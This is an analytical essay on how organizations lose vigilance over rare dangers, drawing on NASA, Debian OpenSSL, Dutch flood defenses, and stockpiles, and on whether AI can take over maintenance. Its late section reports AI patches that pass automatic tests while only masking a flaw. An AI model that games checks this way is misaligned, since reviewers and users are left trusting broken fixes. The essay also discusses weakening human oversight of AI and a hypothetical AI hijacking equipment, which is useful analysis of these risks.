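The *Columbia* investigation is also weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it seems. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the chapter that applies the theory to both accidents. But the presidential commission on *Challenger* had described the same habit in 1986, ten years before Vaughan's book on the subject, concluding that NASA and its contractor accepted growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time".

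### What people learn from a near miss

Experiments show the same habit in people with no launch schedule to meet. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't.

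Choosing the riskier option could be reasonable. If foam has hit a shuttle many times without causing a disaster, foam strikes are probably less dangerous than they might have been. But the participants don't seem to have reasoned this way, because Dillon and Tinsley found that the danger felt smaller to them even though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of its probability. A foam strike is also evidence of a problem, since the shuttle was designed so that none would happen.

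Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, extended the idea to how people prepare for a storm. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people who see a near miss as a disaster they avoided prepare less for the next one, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened prepare more. Evidence from real evacuations is also somewhat encouraging. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after many people had left their homes, and Dow and Cutter (1998) found that this false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year.

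A monitoring laboratory that catches an outbreak early can report that the system worked or that the virus was a week away from spreading out of control. Both may be true, but the second message is more likely to keep people buying filters.

### Two lines that looked like a mistake

Sometimes people remove a protection because nobody remembers what it was for. Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, includes OpenSSL, the encryption library in which researchers later found Heartbleed. OpenSSL mixes unpredictable data into a pool so that it can make secret keys from something an attacker can't guess.

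In 2006 a testing tool warned that two nearly identical lines of OpenSSL's code were reading memory before the program had put anything in it, which is usually a bug. The second line was safe to remove, and OpenSSL already let testers switch it off. Its only comment, "purify complains", referred to warnings from another testing tool, Purify. The first line was essential because it mixed in the unpredictable data, but no comment explained that. A Debian developer asked about both lines on an OpenSSL mailing list, admitting that he didn't know what removing them would do. No one stopped him, and he removed both.

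According to the explanation reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* (2008), removing the lines had crippled the process that made keys unpredictable. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008) reports that Debian computers could then produce only 32,767 different login keys of any given type and size. An attacker who tried ten a second would get through all of them in under an hour. The mistake lasted from September 2006 to May 2008 because the weak keys worked just as well as strong ones in ordinary use.

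The developer was trying to improve the code, and nobody involved was lazy or short of money. A one-sentence comment beside the first line would probably have prevented the mistake. Comparing the keys from a few hundred Debian computers would probably have revealed it, because some of the keys would have matched.

### How much of this is hindsight?

These cases are famous because they ended badly, and knowing the outcome makes the steps toward it look obvious. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the *Challenger* commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a person playing Russian roulette knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's managers made one decision at a time and each seemed correct. Every flight had many faults, and NASA stopped launching for months because of some of them, such as damaged wiring.

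A fair test of normalization would also count the faults that engineers came to accept and that never hurt anyone. There must have been many, but these investigations started from the accidents, just as the malaria review started from places where the disease had come back. They show how standards can slip before a disaster, but they don't measure how often that slippage leads to one. The O-rings are a better example than the foam because engineers left a record of growing concern about them before *Challenger*, while investigators found no such record for the foam.

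Another objection is that organizations should forget some rules. A rule may guard against a danger that no longer exists, and people who follow too many pointless rules may stop taking the important ones seriously. After *Challenger*, NASA reviewed its whole list of critical problems, fixed what it could and shortened the list.

The crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in January 2000 suggests how to tell a safe relaxation of maintenance from a dangerous one. A large screw in the plane's tail controlled its pitch and needed regular greasing. Alaska greased it every 2,500 flight hours, while some other airlines did so every 500, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). Federal regulators had approved Alaska's longer interval and had also let the airline check the screw's threads for wear less often. The NTSB, which investigates air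 crashes in the United States, found that the less frequent greasing made excessive wear more likely, and that the less frequent checks let the wear continue to the point of failure with no opportunity to detect it. If Alaska had greased the screw less often but kept the frequent checks, it might have discovered its mistake before the crash.

### Long quiet periods without carelessness

Some organizations seem to stay careful for decades without a disaster to remind them of the danger. According to *high-reliability theory*, which draws on studies of such organizations, good training and a strong safety culture can prevent serious accidents even with dangerous technology. *Normal accident theory* is more pessimistic. According to this theory, parts of very complex systems will sometimes interact in ways nobody foresaw, and adding safety devices can make this worse.

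The *Columbia* investigators drew on both theories, but their best evidence favors the first. The US Navy's reactor program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the true risk were one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of a record that good would be only 0.4%. The Navy's record is far stronger evidence of safety than 24 shuttle flights.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes several of the program's habits that work against forgetting. Its director serves for at least eight years, and senior headquarters staff regularly rotate through field jobs. The program records the reason for every technical requirement, a record Debian's developer lacked. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to look for its weaknesses themselves. From 1996 the program also taught the lessons of *Challenger* to more than 5,000 of its people, although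 the accident involved a different agency and technology. NASA was not using its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

So a long quiet period doesn't have to lead to carelessness. But the investigators chose the program as a model because it had succeeded, and they did not look for failed organizations with the same habits. They also thought that no organization could avoid accidents forever. The comparison with a hardened world is weaker still because naval crews run their reactors every day. By Benkard's arithmetic, they constantly replace the experience they lose. A team waiting for a pandemic gets no such practice unless somebody arranges it.

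### Testing whether anyone still knows how

Better archives would help, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a division of its weapons program that works on preserving and sharing knowledge. But to find out what the records leave out, someone has to try to do the job using only those records and the people still available, preferably against a deadline. NNSA had a chance to do this for Fogbank at its pilot plant. The work there revealed that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, and GAO concluded that NNSA could have learned more if it had done all the work it had planned.

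NASA missed a similar chance with the foam. It never tested what would happen if a piece hit the front edge of a wing. After the accident, investigators fired foam at a wing panel, and the foam made a large hole in the panel.

How often should an organization test itself? Suppose that a defense has a 10% chance each year of failing unnoticed, that a drill always reveals the failure, and that repair is immediate. The time it spends out of action then depends on the interval between drills:

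| Time between drills | Share of the time that the defense doesn't work |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% |
| 5 years | 22% |
| 10 years | 38% |
| 30 years | 70% |

A drill that misses half of all failures is much less useful. If it were held every year, the defense would be out of action about 14% of the time. Announcing a drill makes such misses more likely, because people can read the manual, borrow an expert or change the filters the night before.

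In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners may have failed because they hardly ever met a real attacker. Inactivity and lack of money are not good explanations, since the screeners worked every day for an agency that spent billions of dollars a year.

Evidence that such tests lead to lasting improvement is harder to find. The Fogbank and airport cases show that a test can expose weakness, but neither includes a comparison with similar organizations that didn't test themselves. The airport screeners had to retrain after the 2015 results became public. When investigators tested them again two years later, the screeners reportedly still missed about 80% of the items.

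## Arrangements that have kept protection in place

On the night of January 31, 1953, a North Sea storm broke dikes across the southwest of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The sea hasn't flooded the country on that scale since, and most Dutch people know the disaster only from school or their grandparents. But upkeep doesn't always fall once a threat fades from memory. The country still spends just over €11 billion a year, about 1% of GDP, on flood defense, fresh water and adapting to climate change, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026).

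### How high should a dike be?

Within weeks of the flood the government set up a Delta Committee, whose plans led to a chain of dams and storm barriers that engineers finished in 1997. The committee also wanted to know how much protection was enough, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out an answer. In a simplified version, let p be the yearly chance of a flood, V the damage it would do and r the interest rate. All future floods together then cost pV/r in today's money. If each small addition to a dike's height reduces p at a rate α per meter, it saves αpV/r per meter. Building higher is worthwhile until that saving equals the cost of a meter, k, so the right chance of flooding is

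p = kr/(αV).

This formula takes account of the wealth behind the dike, V, but not public fear. If V grows by 2% a year and nothing else changes, the acceptable chance of a flood halves every 35 years, so even a dike that never lost a centimeter would become too low. A country that followed van Dantzig would therefore raise its dikes as it got richer, whereas the imaginary town in the flood-memory model raised its levees only after a flood.

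In practice, the Dutch needed some scares too. Local people objected to losing old houses and landscapes, which held up work on the river dikes for years. Then the Maas flooded parts of Limburg in 1993, and in 1995 high rivers forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes. The work sped up, and safety standards became law in 1996.

The latest standards, from 2017, are a better counterexample to the claim that effort follows visible threat, because no Dutch disaster prompted them. The infrastructure ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023), explains that the population had grown, the economy had changed and engineers knew more about floods. By 2050, nobody behind the main dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The Delta Programme's *Delta Decision* also requires stronger protection where a flood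 could kill many people or do great economic damage.

### Who inspects and who pays

In the Netherlands, 21 regional water boards and Rijkswaterstaat, the national water agency, look after about 3,500 km of main flood defenses. By law they must assess all of these defenses at least every 12 years, and a separate inspectorate supervises the assessments. The interval was six years until 2023, but each manager also writes a safety report every year, according to *Bouwwerk hoogwaterbescherming* by ENW, a network of flood experts.

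Dutch water boards are older than the Dutch state. Residents elect most of their members, and the boards levy their own taxes. Only about a quarter of voters took part when the boards held separate elections by mail in 2008, but the boards kept collecting their taxes. They can't move the money to schools or hospitals, because they don't run any. American states could move money between programs within their health block grants, and tuberculosis control lost funding.

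When a Dutch water board strengthens a dike, the national government pays 50% of the cost, all the boards together pay 40% and the board concerned pays 10%, a minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Sharing most of the cost lets a poor board afford an expensive dike, and paying 10% itself gives the board a reason not to waste money. The government's half comes from the Delta Fund, a separate part of the national budget that is planned years ahead.

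### Why 62% of the dikes fail

The first full assessment under the 2017 standards graded 237 sections as they stood at the end of 2022. Each section has a legal limit on its chance of flooding and a stricter warning level, which is meant to give its manager time to start work before the section reaches the limit.

| Grade | Condition | Share of sections |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | Meets the warning level | 28% |
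| B | Meets the legal limit but not the warning level | 10% |
| C | Fails both | 36% |
| D | Fails both by a wide margin | 26% |

The inspectorate reported in *Landelijk veiligheidsbeeld primaire keringen* (2023) that 62% of Dutch flood defence sections fail the legal standard. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the standards describe what the dikes will need to withstand in 2050, and managers have until then to meet them. A single weak point is also enough for a whole section to fail. In some cases the calculated chance of flooding was higher than experienced managers expected, partly because the models used cautious assumptions.

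These explanations are only partial. Managers estimate that almost 2,000 km, more than half the total, need strengthening, up from an estimate of 1,500 km in 2014. The final figure may be lower, since a section often needs work on only part of its length.

Neglect doesn't seem to be the main cause. The dunes along the North Sea pass almost everywhere, which the ministry attributes to projects that repaired weak points and to the sand it regularly adds to hold the coastline in place. Most of the D grades are along the rivers, which an earlier program had widened to lower the water. Engineers later learned that many of the river dikes were also weaker than they had thought. For example, water can seep under a dike and carry sand away until the dike gives way.

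Money is a bigger problem. The ministry put the cost of strengthening the dikes by 2050 at roughly €24 billion, with a 70% chance of falling between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion. The government and the water boards had agreed to contribute €450 million a year, or €12.6 billion by 2050. At that rate, €24 billion of work would take until about 2076. They have since added money, but Deltaprogramma, the national flood and water program, expects the share of people with the basic level of protection to rise only from 80% in 2020 to 83% in 2030. To reach everyone by 2050, the share would then have to rise 8.5 points a decade, nearly three times as fast, although progress may come in jumps as large projects finish.

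The funding gap for the whole program has widened too. Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* gives an older estimate that €27.4 billion was available for the work to 2050 and €30.8 billion was needed. The 2026 edition of the Delta Programme lists about €29 billion as available and €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, as needed.

The Delta Fund is not fully protected from ordinary budget politics either. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Wijziging van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds (J) voor het jaar 2026* (2026) raises the fund's 2026 budget from €1.92 billion to €2.05 billion, mainly by taking €225 million from 2027. The government will also hold back part of the fund's inflation adjustment from 2028. One such cut is small, but a fund that received only half of a 2% adjustment every year for 20 years would lose about 18% of its purchasing power without anyone voting to cut it.

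In September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, told the cabinet that the Netherlands should spend at least 2% of GDP on water and start preparing now to replace the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam. New pumps at IJmuiden alone would cost about €2 billion. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) explains that the climate is changing faster than planners had expected.

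The Dutch have therefore not kept their defenses up to their own standard. The pessimistic argument is right about that, but complacency is a poor explanation, since the country tightened its standards without a flood to prompt it. The argument's prediction that the gap will stay hidden is more clearly wrong. Dutch officials learned without a disaster which sections are too weak and roughly what they would cost to repair.

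### Finland and Sweden after the Cold War

Finland has kept up its defenses against a danger it has not experienced since 1944. It has about 50,500 civil-defense shelters, with room for some 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. The law requires developers to include a shelter in most large new buildings, so buyers and tenants pay for it. Many shelters serve as parking garages, sports halls or swimming pools in peacetime. With daily use, somebody will notice a flood or a broken fan, though this doesn't prove that the blast doors work.

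Finland also stores grain, fuel and medical supplies. A levy on energy pays for much of this through a fund outside the regular state budget. For many years the rate on electricity was 0.013 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that used 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year paid 65 cents, so politicians had little to gain by promising to abolish the charge.

Sweden, by contrast, sold off most of its emergency stocks after the Cold War, stopped requiring new shelters in 2002 and largely gave up planning for war at home. This was mainly a deliberate decision, though complacency may have played a part. Russia was weak, and planners expected to have time to rebuild if the outlook worsened. Sweden resumed planning in 2015, after Russia seized Crimea, and was still rebuilding in 2026.

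In the spring of 2020, Finnish hospitals could draw on stored masks while Swedish hospitals struggled to find protective equipment. But some of the Finnish masks had expired, and a rushed order from China brought masks that hospitals couldn't use. The head of the stockpile agency then resigned.

Running down a defense makes sense only if warning of an attack comes early enough to rebuild. Suppose that upkeep costs 1 unit a year and rebuilding from nothing costs 15. A country that stops upkeep for 20 years and then rebuilds saves 5 units. But if rebuilding takes ten years and the warning comes only three years before the attack, the country will have less than a third of its defenses when the attack comes. Sweden's decision to run down its defenses looked sensible for more than two decades of peace, and Finland's shelters have so far not been used in war. In computer security, the Swedish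 approach would be reckless, because a new model can break a hardened network within months of an older one failing to.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of institutions, because Finland has a border of more than 1,300 km with Russia and Sweden has none. Finns may have kept their shelters because they never stopped feeling threatened, in which case the levy and the building law result from public concern and can't replace it.

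### Learning from flights that land safely

Airliners seldom crash, but their crews have near misses every day, and aviation has found ways to learn from them. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but doesn't learn who sent a report, and it generally doesn't penalize people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

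Crash investigation is separate too. The NTSB can't write rules, so it has no rules of its own to defend when it explains an accident. Passengers pay a ticket tax into a trust fund that covers most of the FAA's budget. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett estimates that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight, worldwide, fell from about 1 in 350,000 around 1970 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and navigation account for part of this, and nobody has measured how much is due to the reporting.

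People can fail to act on a danger even when they are often reminded of it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other there, about 13 a day. The FAA had this data but left the helicopter route in place. Near misses this frequent look like normal traffic, much as damaged O-rings came to look normal at NASA.

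### What keeps the money coming

The Dutch water board taxes and the Finnish levy bring in money every year unless politicians act to stop them. The American ticket tax is less secure, because it expires unless Congress extends it. In the summer of 2011 Congress failed to extend it in time, and the tax lapsed for about two weeks. Pandemic preparedness in the United States is even less secure, because Congress has to decide each year whether to fund it.

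An earmarked tax can still fall short if it doesn't keep up with inflation. The US federal gasoline tax, which pays for highways, has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993 and has lost more than half its value. Congress has had to top up the highway fund from general revenue since 2008. A charge that rises with prices or property values would hold its value better.

Users who pay for a service have a reason to complain when it is poor, as airline passengers do when flights stop. But this works only to the extent that the users themselves benefit, and much of the benefit of a restaurant's air filter goes to people who never eat there.

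A legal standard gives officials something to measure against, and independent inspection makes it harder for the people responsible to overrate their own work. Neither provides money for repairs, and the Dutch had both when they found themselves about €11 billion short. A fund without a standard, however, can pay for the wrong things for years.

Small reminders help sustain attention if someone has to respond to them. Dutch dike managers had one in the winter of 2023–24, when there was prolonged high water. ENW's *Water tegen de dijk 2023 2024* describes the high water as not very exceptional, yet it demanded a great deal of work. Burrowing animals and driftwood damaged some dikes, and managers saw how stretches under construction behave in high water. The Maeslant barrier also closes every year for a public test, which would reveal at least some failures.

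The evidence for all this comes from a handful of successes in rich countries. Each combined several arrangements, so these cases cannot show whether a tax or inspection would have been enough without the other.

### Five years of updates

The EU is trying to make upkeep a legal duty for software and connected devices. Its Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, requires manufacturers to fix security flaws for as long as a product is expected to be in use, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must also tell buyers when support will end. Companies that break the main rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

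Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have been required since September 11, 2026, to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty to provide updates starts on December 11, 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

Five years of support can be too short for a device that lasts ten. If people find and fix 2% of a product's remaining flaws each month, roughly the rate implied by the OpenBSD data, about 30% of the original flaws remain after five years of support and 9% after ten. AI should help find flaws faster, which would leave fewer when support ends, but it would also help attackers find the rest.

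The duty covers some of the worst gaps in repair. A company that sells a device must deal with flaws in the open-source components inside it, and if it writes a fix, it must share the code with the component's maintainers. That could relieve volunteers who now face a backlog of thousands of reports. Volunteers who don't sell their software have no duty to support it.

The update duty doesn't cover products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, so millions of old routers will stay as they are. A bankrupt manufacturer can't write updates either, and only has to warn authorities and users before it closes. National regulators will enforce the law, so a government could weaken it without repealing it if it gave them too few staff.

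### Suing the owner of a hijacked machine

Buterin suggests liability instead. If an AI took over equipment on the way to causing a catastrophe, the equipment's owner or operator would have to pay for some of the harm. He argues that this would give a very broad group a reason to secure computers and biological laboratories. He concedes that holding only the AI's users liable has a weakness, because a user may be anonymous or unable to pay. He expects equipment owners to be richer.

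Many would still be too poor to pay for the harm they might contribute to. Suppose a hospital with €50 million in assets could spend €1 million a year on security and so cut its yearly chance of contributing to a €100 billion catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The spending would prevent €9 million of expected harm a year, so it would be well worth it for society. But the hospital can lose no more than it owns, so the spending would reduce its own expected losses by only €4,500 a year, and it would be better off financially taking the risk.

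Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. An insurer that might owe €1 billion has a reason to inspect the hospital every year and charge more if its systems are out of date. But insurers would have to price a disaster that has never happened, and they already exclude some large cyberattacks from their policies. Courts would also have to divide the blame among the owners of perhaps 100,000 hijacked machines, some of whom had installed every update. And insurance would do little about militaries, a limit that Buterin acknowledges for liability in general.

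A more basic problem is that liability only works if people take the threat seriously. It deters a manager who knows about the danger and would otherwise leave others to bear the harm, but a manager who thinks the catastrophe will never come won't worry about the lawsuit either. A tax bill or an annual inspection arrives whether or not the manager believes in the threat, so taxes and inspections are better remedies for complacency. Liability would work best alongside them, or for smaller attacks that happen often enough to produce regular lawsuits.

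### A threat nobody has seen for 50 years

The dunes on the Dutch coast are in good condition more than 70 years after the last great sea flood. But the Dutch have regular reminders of the danger, because anyone can see the sea and winter storms push it against the dikes. About nine million people live in areas that could flood, so many voters have a stake in maintaining the defenses. People get no such reminders of the threat from an engineered disease, and few know whether they live somewhere vulnerable to it.

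Smallpox, last caught naturally in 1977, is a closer example. By 2001 the United States had only about 15 million doses of vaccine left. After the anthrax letters it bought enough for the whole population, and in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion in advance, over ten years, for drugs and vaccines against such threats. The country is now far better protected against a disease that no longer circulates than it was 25 years ago, but it took an attack with a different germ to start the effort. Protected funding then kept it going after the scare.

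The same program shows that locking in protection can have drawbacks. Anthrax vaccine reportedly took up nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for much of the 2010s, while the masks used in the 2009 flu pandemic were not replaced. If officials can't divert money in a quiet year, they also can't move it when the danger changes. A shelter rule also adds to the price of housing every year, whether or not war is likely.

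A long period without attacks is weak evidence that a rare danger has become obsolete. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 500, a country has a 90% chance of getting through 50 years without one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 5,000, that rises to 99%. Fifty peaceful years therefore barely help a government tell which risk it faces. Yet a defense that costs 0.1% of GDP a year against an attack that would cost 50% is worth paying for only if the yearly chance is above 1 in 500. The absence of attacks is thus a bad reason to cut the budget, though the fact that the budget has survived isn't evidence that the danger remains.

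Regular reviews can help by examining the threat itself, including who could now make the weapon and how quickly the defense could be rebuilt. The Dutch reconsider their water strategy every six years, and the latest review did more than ask for higher dikes. Verdaas, the official responsible for water, warned that technology alone won't be enough and that some farmers will have to live with saltier soil. He still wants to double the budget, and he may well be right. But an official whose job is water is unlikely to be the first to notice if the country needs less protection from it, so the power to end a defense probably belongs with someone who doesn't run it.

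## Whether AI can take over the upkeep

Taxes, inspections and legal standards keep people maintaining a defense after they have stopped worrying about the threat. AI could do the maintenance, making it less dependent on people's worry. A program can check its ten-thousandth log file as carefully as its first, even after thirty years without an incident. It could test a defense every night, repair any faults it finds and record why each part is there. If it did all this for a small fraction of what people cost, the maintenance could survive a budget cut that would have ended it if people did the work.

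Having AI take over the upkeep is the best reply to the pessimistic argument because it doesn't require voters or officials to behave any better than they did after past floods and epidemics. Almost all the evidence that AI can do this comes from software.

### A year's work in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a very large repair job done with AI. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and his team was constantly fixing memory errors. In May 2026, he had Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a memory-safe language.

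He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and kept correcting the code until it passed all of Bun's roughly 60,000 existing tests.

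The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year, and that the team would never have attempted it. The translation broke 19 things that used to work, which the team has since fixed, and the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

GitHub similarly moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in 14.5 weeks, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). The AI cost about $120,000, and the lead engineer spent roughly three weeks of his time on the project, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The team released 135 versions during the rewrite, so users didn't have to wait for it to finish. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, the lead engineer, Toub (2026),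 writes that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and GitHub sells Copilot, so both have a reason to present these projects favorably.

Most upkeep is small jobs, and AI does those too. Microsoft reports that over ten months, an AI agent proposed 878 changes to the core of .NET, a programming platform that took decades to build. Engineers accepted 535 of them.

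Cheap maintenance could help small organizations most. They can't afford large security teams or the most talented specialists, as Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. But Lohn expects AI to help defenders in some ways and attackers in others, and doesn't predict who will gain more.

### Replacing code instead of patching it

A patch removes one flaw, but programmers who keep making the same kind of mistake will soon add another. Bun's developers tested their code heavily and still found memory errors in release after release. Rust's compiler rejects most of these errors, so moving to Rust lowers λ, the number of new flaws each month. The rate stays lower even if the team later shrinks.

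For example, Bun's old Zig code contained a mistake that could make it write just past the end of a list. Claude copied the mistake into Rust, and a second error in the translation made it more likely to cause trouble. When it did, the Rust version stopped with an error instead of overwriting whatever came next in memory. Attackers look for bugs that allow that kind of overwriting. Zig can also check for writes past the end of a list, but Bun's developers had used a faster setting on Mac and Linux that leaves the check out.

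The protection is incomplete because about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in marked sections where the compiler allows riskier operations, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries. GitHub's project provides evidence about cost but little about security, because its old language, TypeScript, already managed memory automatically.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that most of the techniques for building secure computers have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. They see the main obstacle as a multi-trillion-dollar software industry already built on insecure foundations. They suggest growing secure systems alongside the old ones, much as building codes require owners to reinforce against earthquakes when they renovate. AI makes building those secure systems far cheaper. But they also doubt that people would want them. They expect organizations to respond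 to a major breach by spending more on familiar methods that don't work, because those count as best practice and anything better looks experimental.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

In 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%.

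A patch that passes every automatic check can still be wrong. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, gave the same flaws to two simpler AI agents using a model from February 2025. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches stopped a crash without fixing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. The winning team did better, with 84% of its patches correct. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so today's error rates are probably lower.

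The cost of human review may be a more lasting problem. The models cost $341 to run, and people then spent two person-weeks reviewing 110 patches. At $100 an hour, that review would cost $8,000, more than 20 times as much as the AI. As AI gets cheaper, review becomes nearly all of the cost, and an organization under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut it. Review is also slow, which is partly why volunteers haven't been able to patch flaws as fast as Project Glasswing reports them.

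### A kernel with a proof

*Formal verification* could take over some of this checking. It means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof covering about 8,700 lines of code. A computer program checked every step of the proof, which was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, including the time to build the tools.

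A proof about a program needs no upkeep unless someone changes the program. But people want new features, and adding them means updating the proof. One simple addition to the seL4 kernel took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and the repair took about a year of one person's work, or 17% of the original effort. That much work gives developers a reason to freeze a verified program or to change it without updating the proof.

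AI can now write long computer-checked proofs, so this upkeep should take far less human effort. Proofs suit AI unusually well because the checker rejects any faulty step, so nobody has to trust the author or read 200,000 lines of proof. People still have to read the specification, which is much shorter, and check that the AI hasn't weakened it to make the proof easier.

But a verification proof only applies when its assumptions hold. In 2018 researchers revealed that programs could steal secrets from many common processors by measuring small differences in timing, a kind of attack that seL4's proof did not cover. And nobody can write the specification for a lot of software. An email filter should block fraud, but there is no mathematical definition of a fraudulent email.

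### Supervisors who stop checking

Where there is no proof, people are supposed to monitor the AI. *Automation complacency* occurs when people supervising an automated system check it less. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews older research on this, much of it using simulated flying. In one experiment, people did two jobs by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, whether high or low, but about 80% when its reliability kept changing. People whose only job was to watch the gauges caught almost all the failures.

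Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem among 44 doctors who were given diagnoses suggested by an AI model. Doctors whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who saw no such errors. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers.

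Many software teams don't check AI-written code at all. Amplifying, a site that tracks AI coding tools, looked at 268 AI-written changes that established public projects accepted in July and August 2026 and found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them. The sample is small, and some changes may have been trivial. Jovanović points out that nobody read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code either, though colleagues did review the work.

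Less checking cancels part of the benefit of better AI. Suppose an AI maintainer makes 100 mistakes a year and its supervisor catches 80, which leaves 20. A better model makes only 20, but the supervisor, who rarely sees a mistake, catches only four. That leaves 16, so a fivefold improvement in the AI has made the software only slightly safer. If the better model also makes five times as many changes and the supervisor still catches one mistake in five, 80 get through.

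One reasonable reply is that supervisors should check less as a system improves, and spend their time where mistakes would do the most harm. Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its coding agent found something like this. Experienced users let the agent act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. That doesn't catch mistakes that look fine, such as the weak Debian keys, which worked perfectly in ordinary use.

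A better remedy is to plant mistakes. Airport X-ray machines occasionally show screeners fake images of weapons, which keeps them looking and measures how many they miss. A company could similarly add known flaws to its AI's work, then remove any that the reviewers overlooked.

### Skills that nobody practices

Supervisors also need to know how to do the job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight bowel growths that can turn into cancer. It compares the examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 examinations, so the drop wasn't due to inexperience.

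The study doesn't prove that the AI was responsible, because nobody assigned patients at random. The clinics also got much busier, with 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Even with the AI, doctors in the second period found growths in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without it. If the AI helps at all, something else must have changed, perhaps the patients or the time available for each one.

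Any loss of skill would matter only when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Few people worry, for example, that accountants have become slower at long division. But an attacker may make the AI unavailable, and the cases it can't handle are likely to be the hardest ones. Organizations could schedule regular days of work without AI, as they schedule fire drills, although a manager looking for savings would see those days as waste.

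AI can also partly remedy institutional forgetting by preserving skills that would otherwise leave with the staff. In *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, Turner (2026) describes a tool for programs whose author has moved on. It works out the rules that the old code follows, notes where each one comes from, and compares the old and new versions on the same inputs. It also inserts deliberate defects to check whether the tests detect them. However, Osmani (2026) warns in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that in old systems much of the knowledge is outside the code, including in what other teams have come to expect. An AI can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down, but it can ask the people who know it before they retire.

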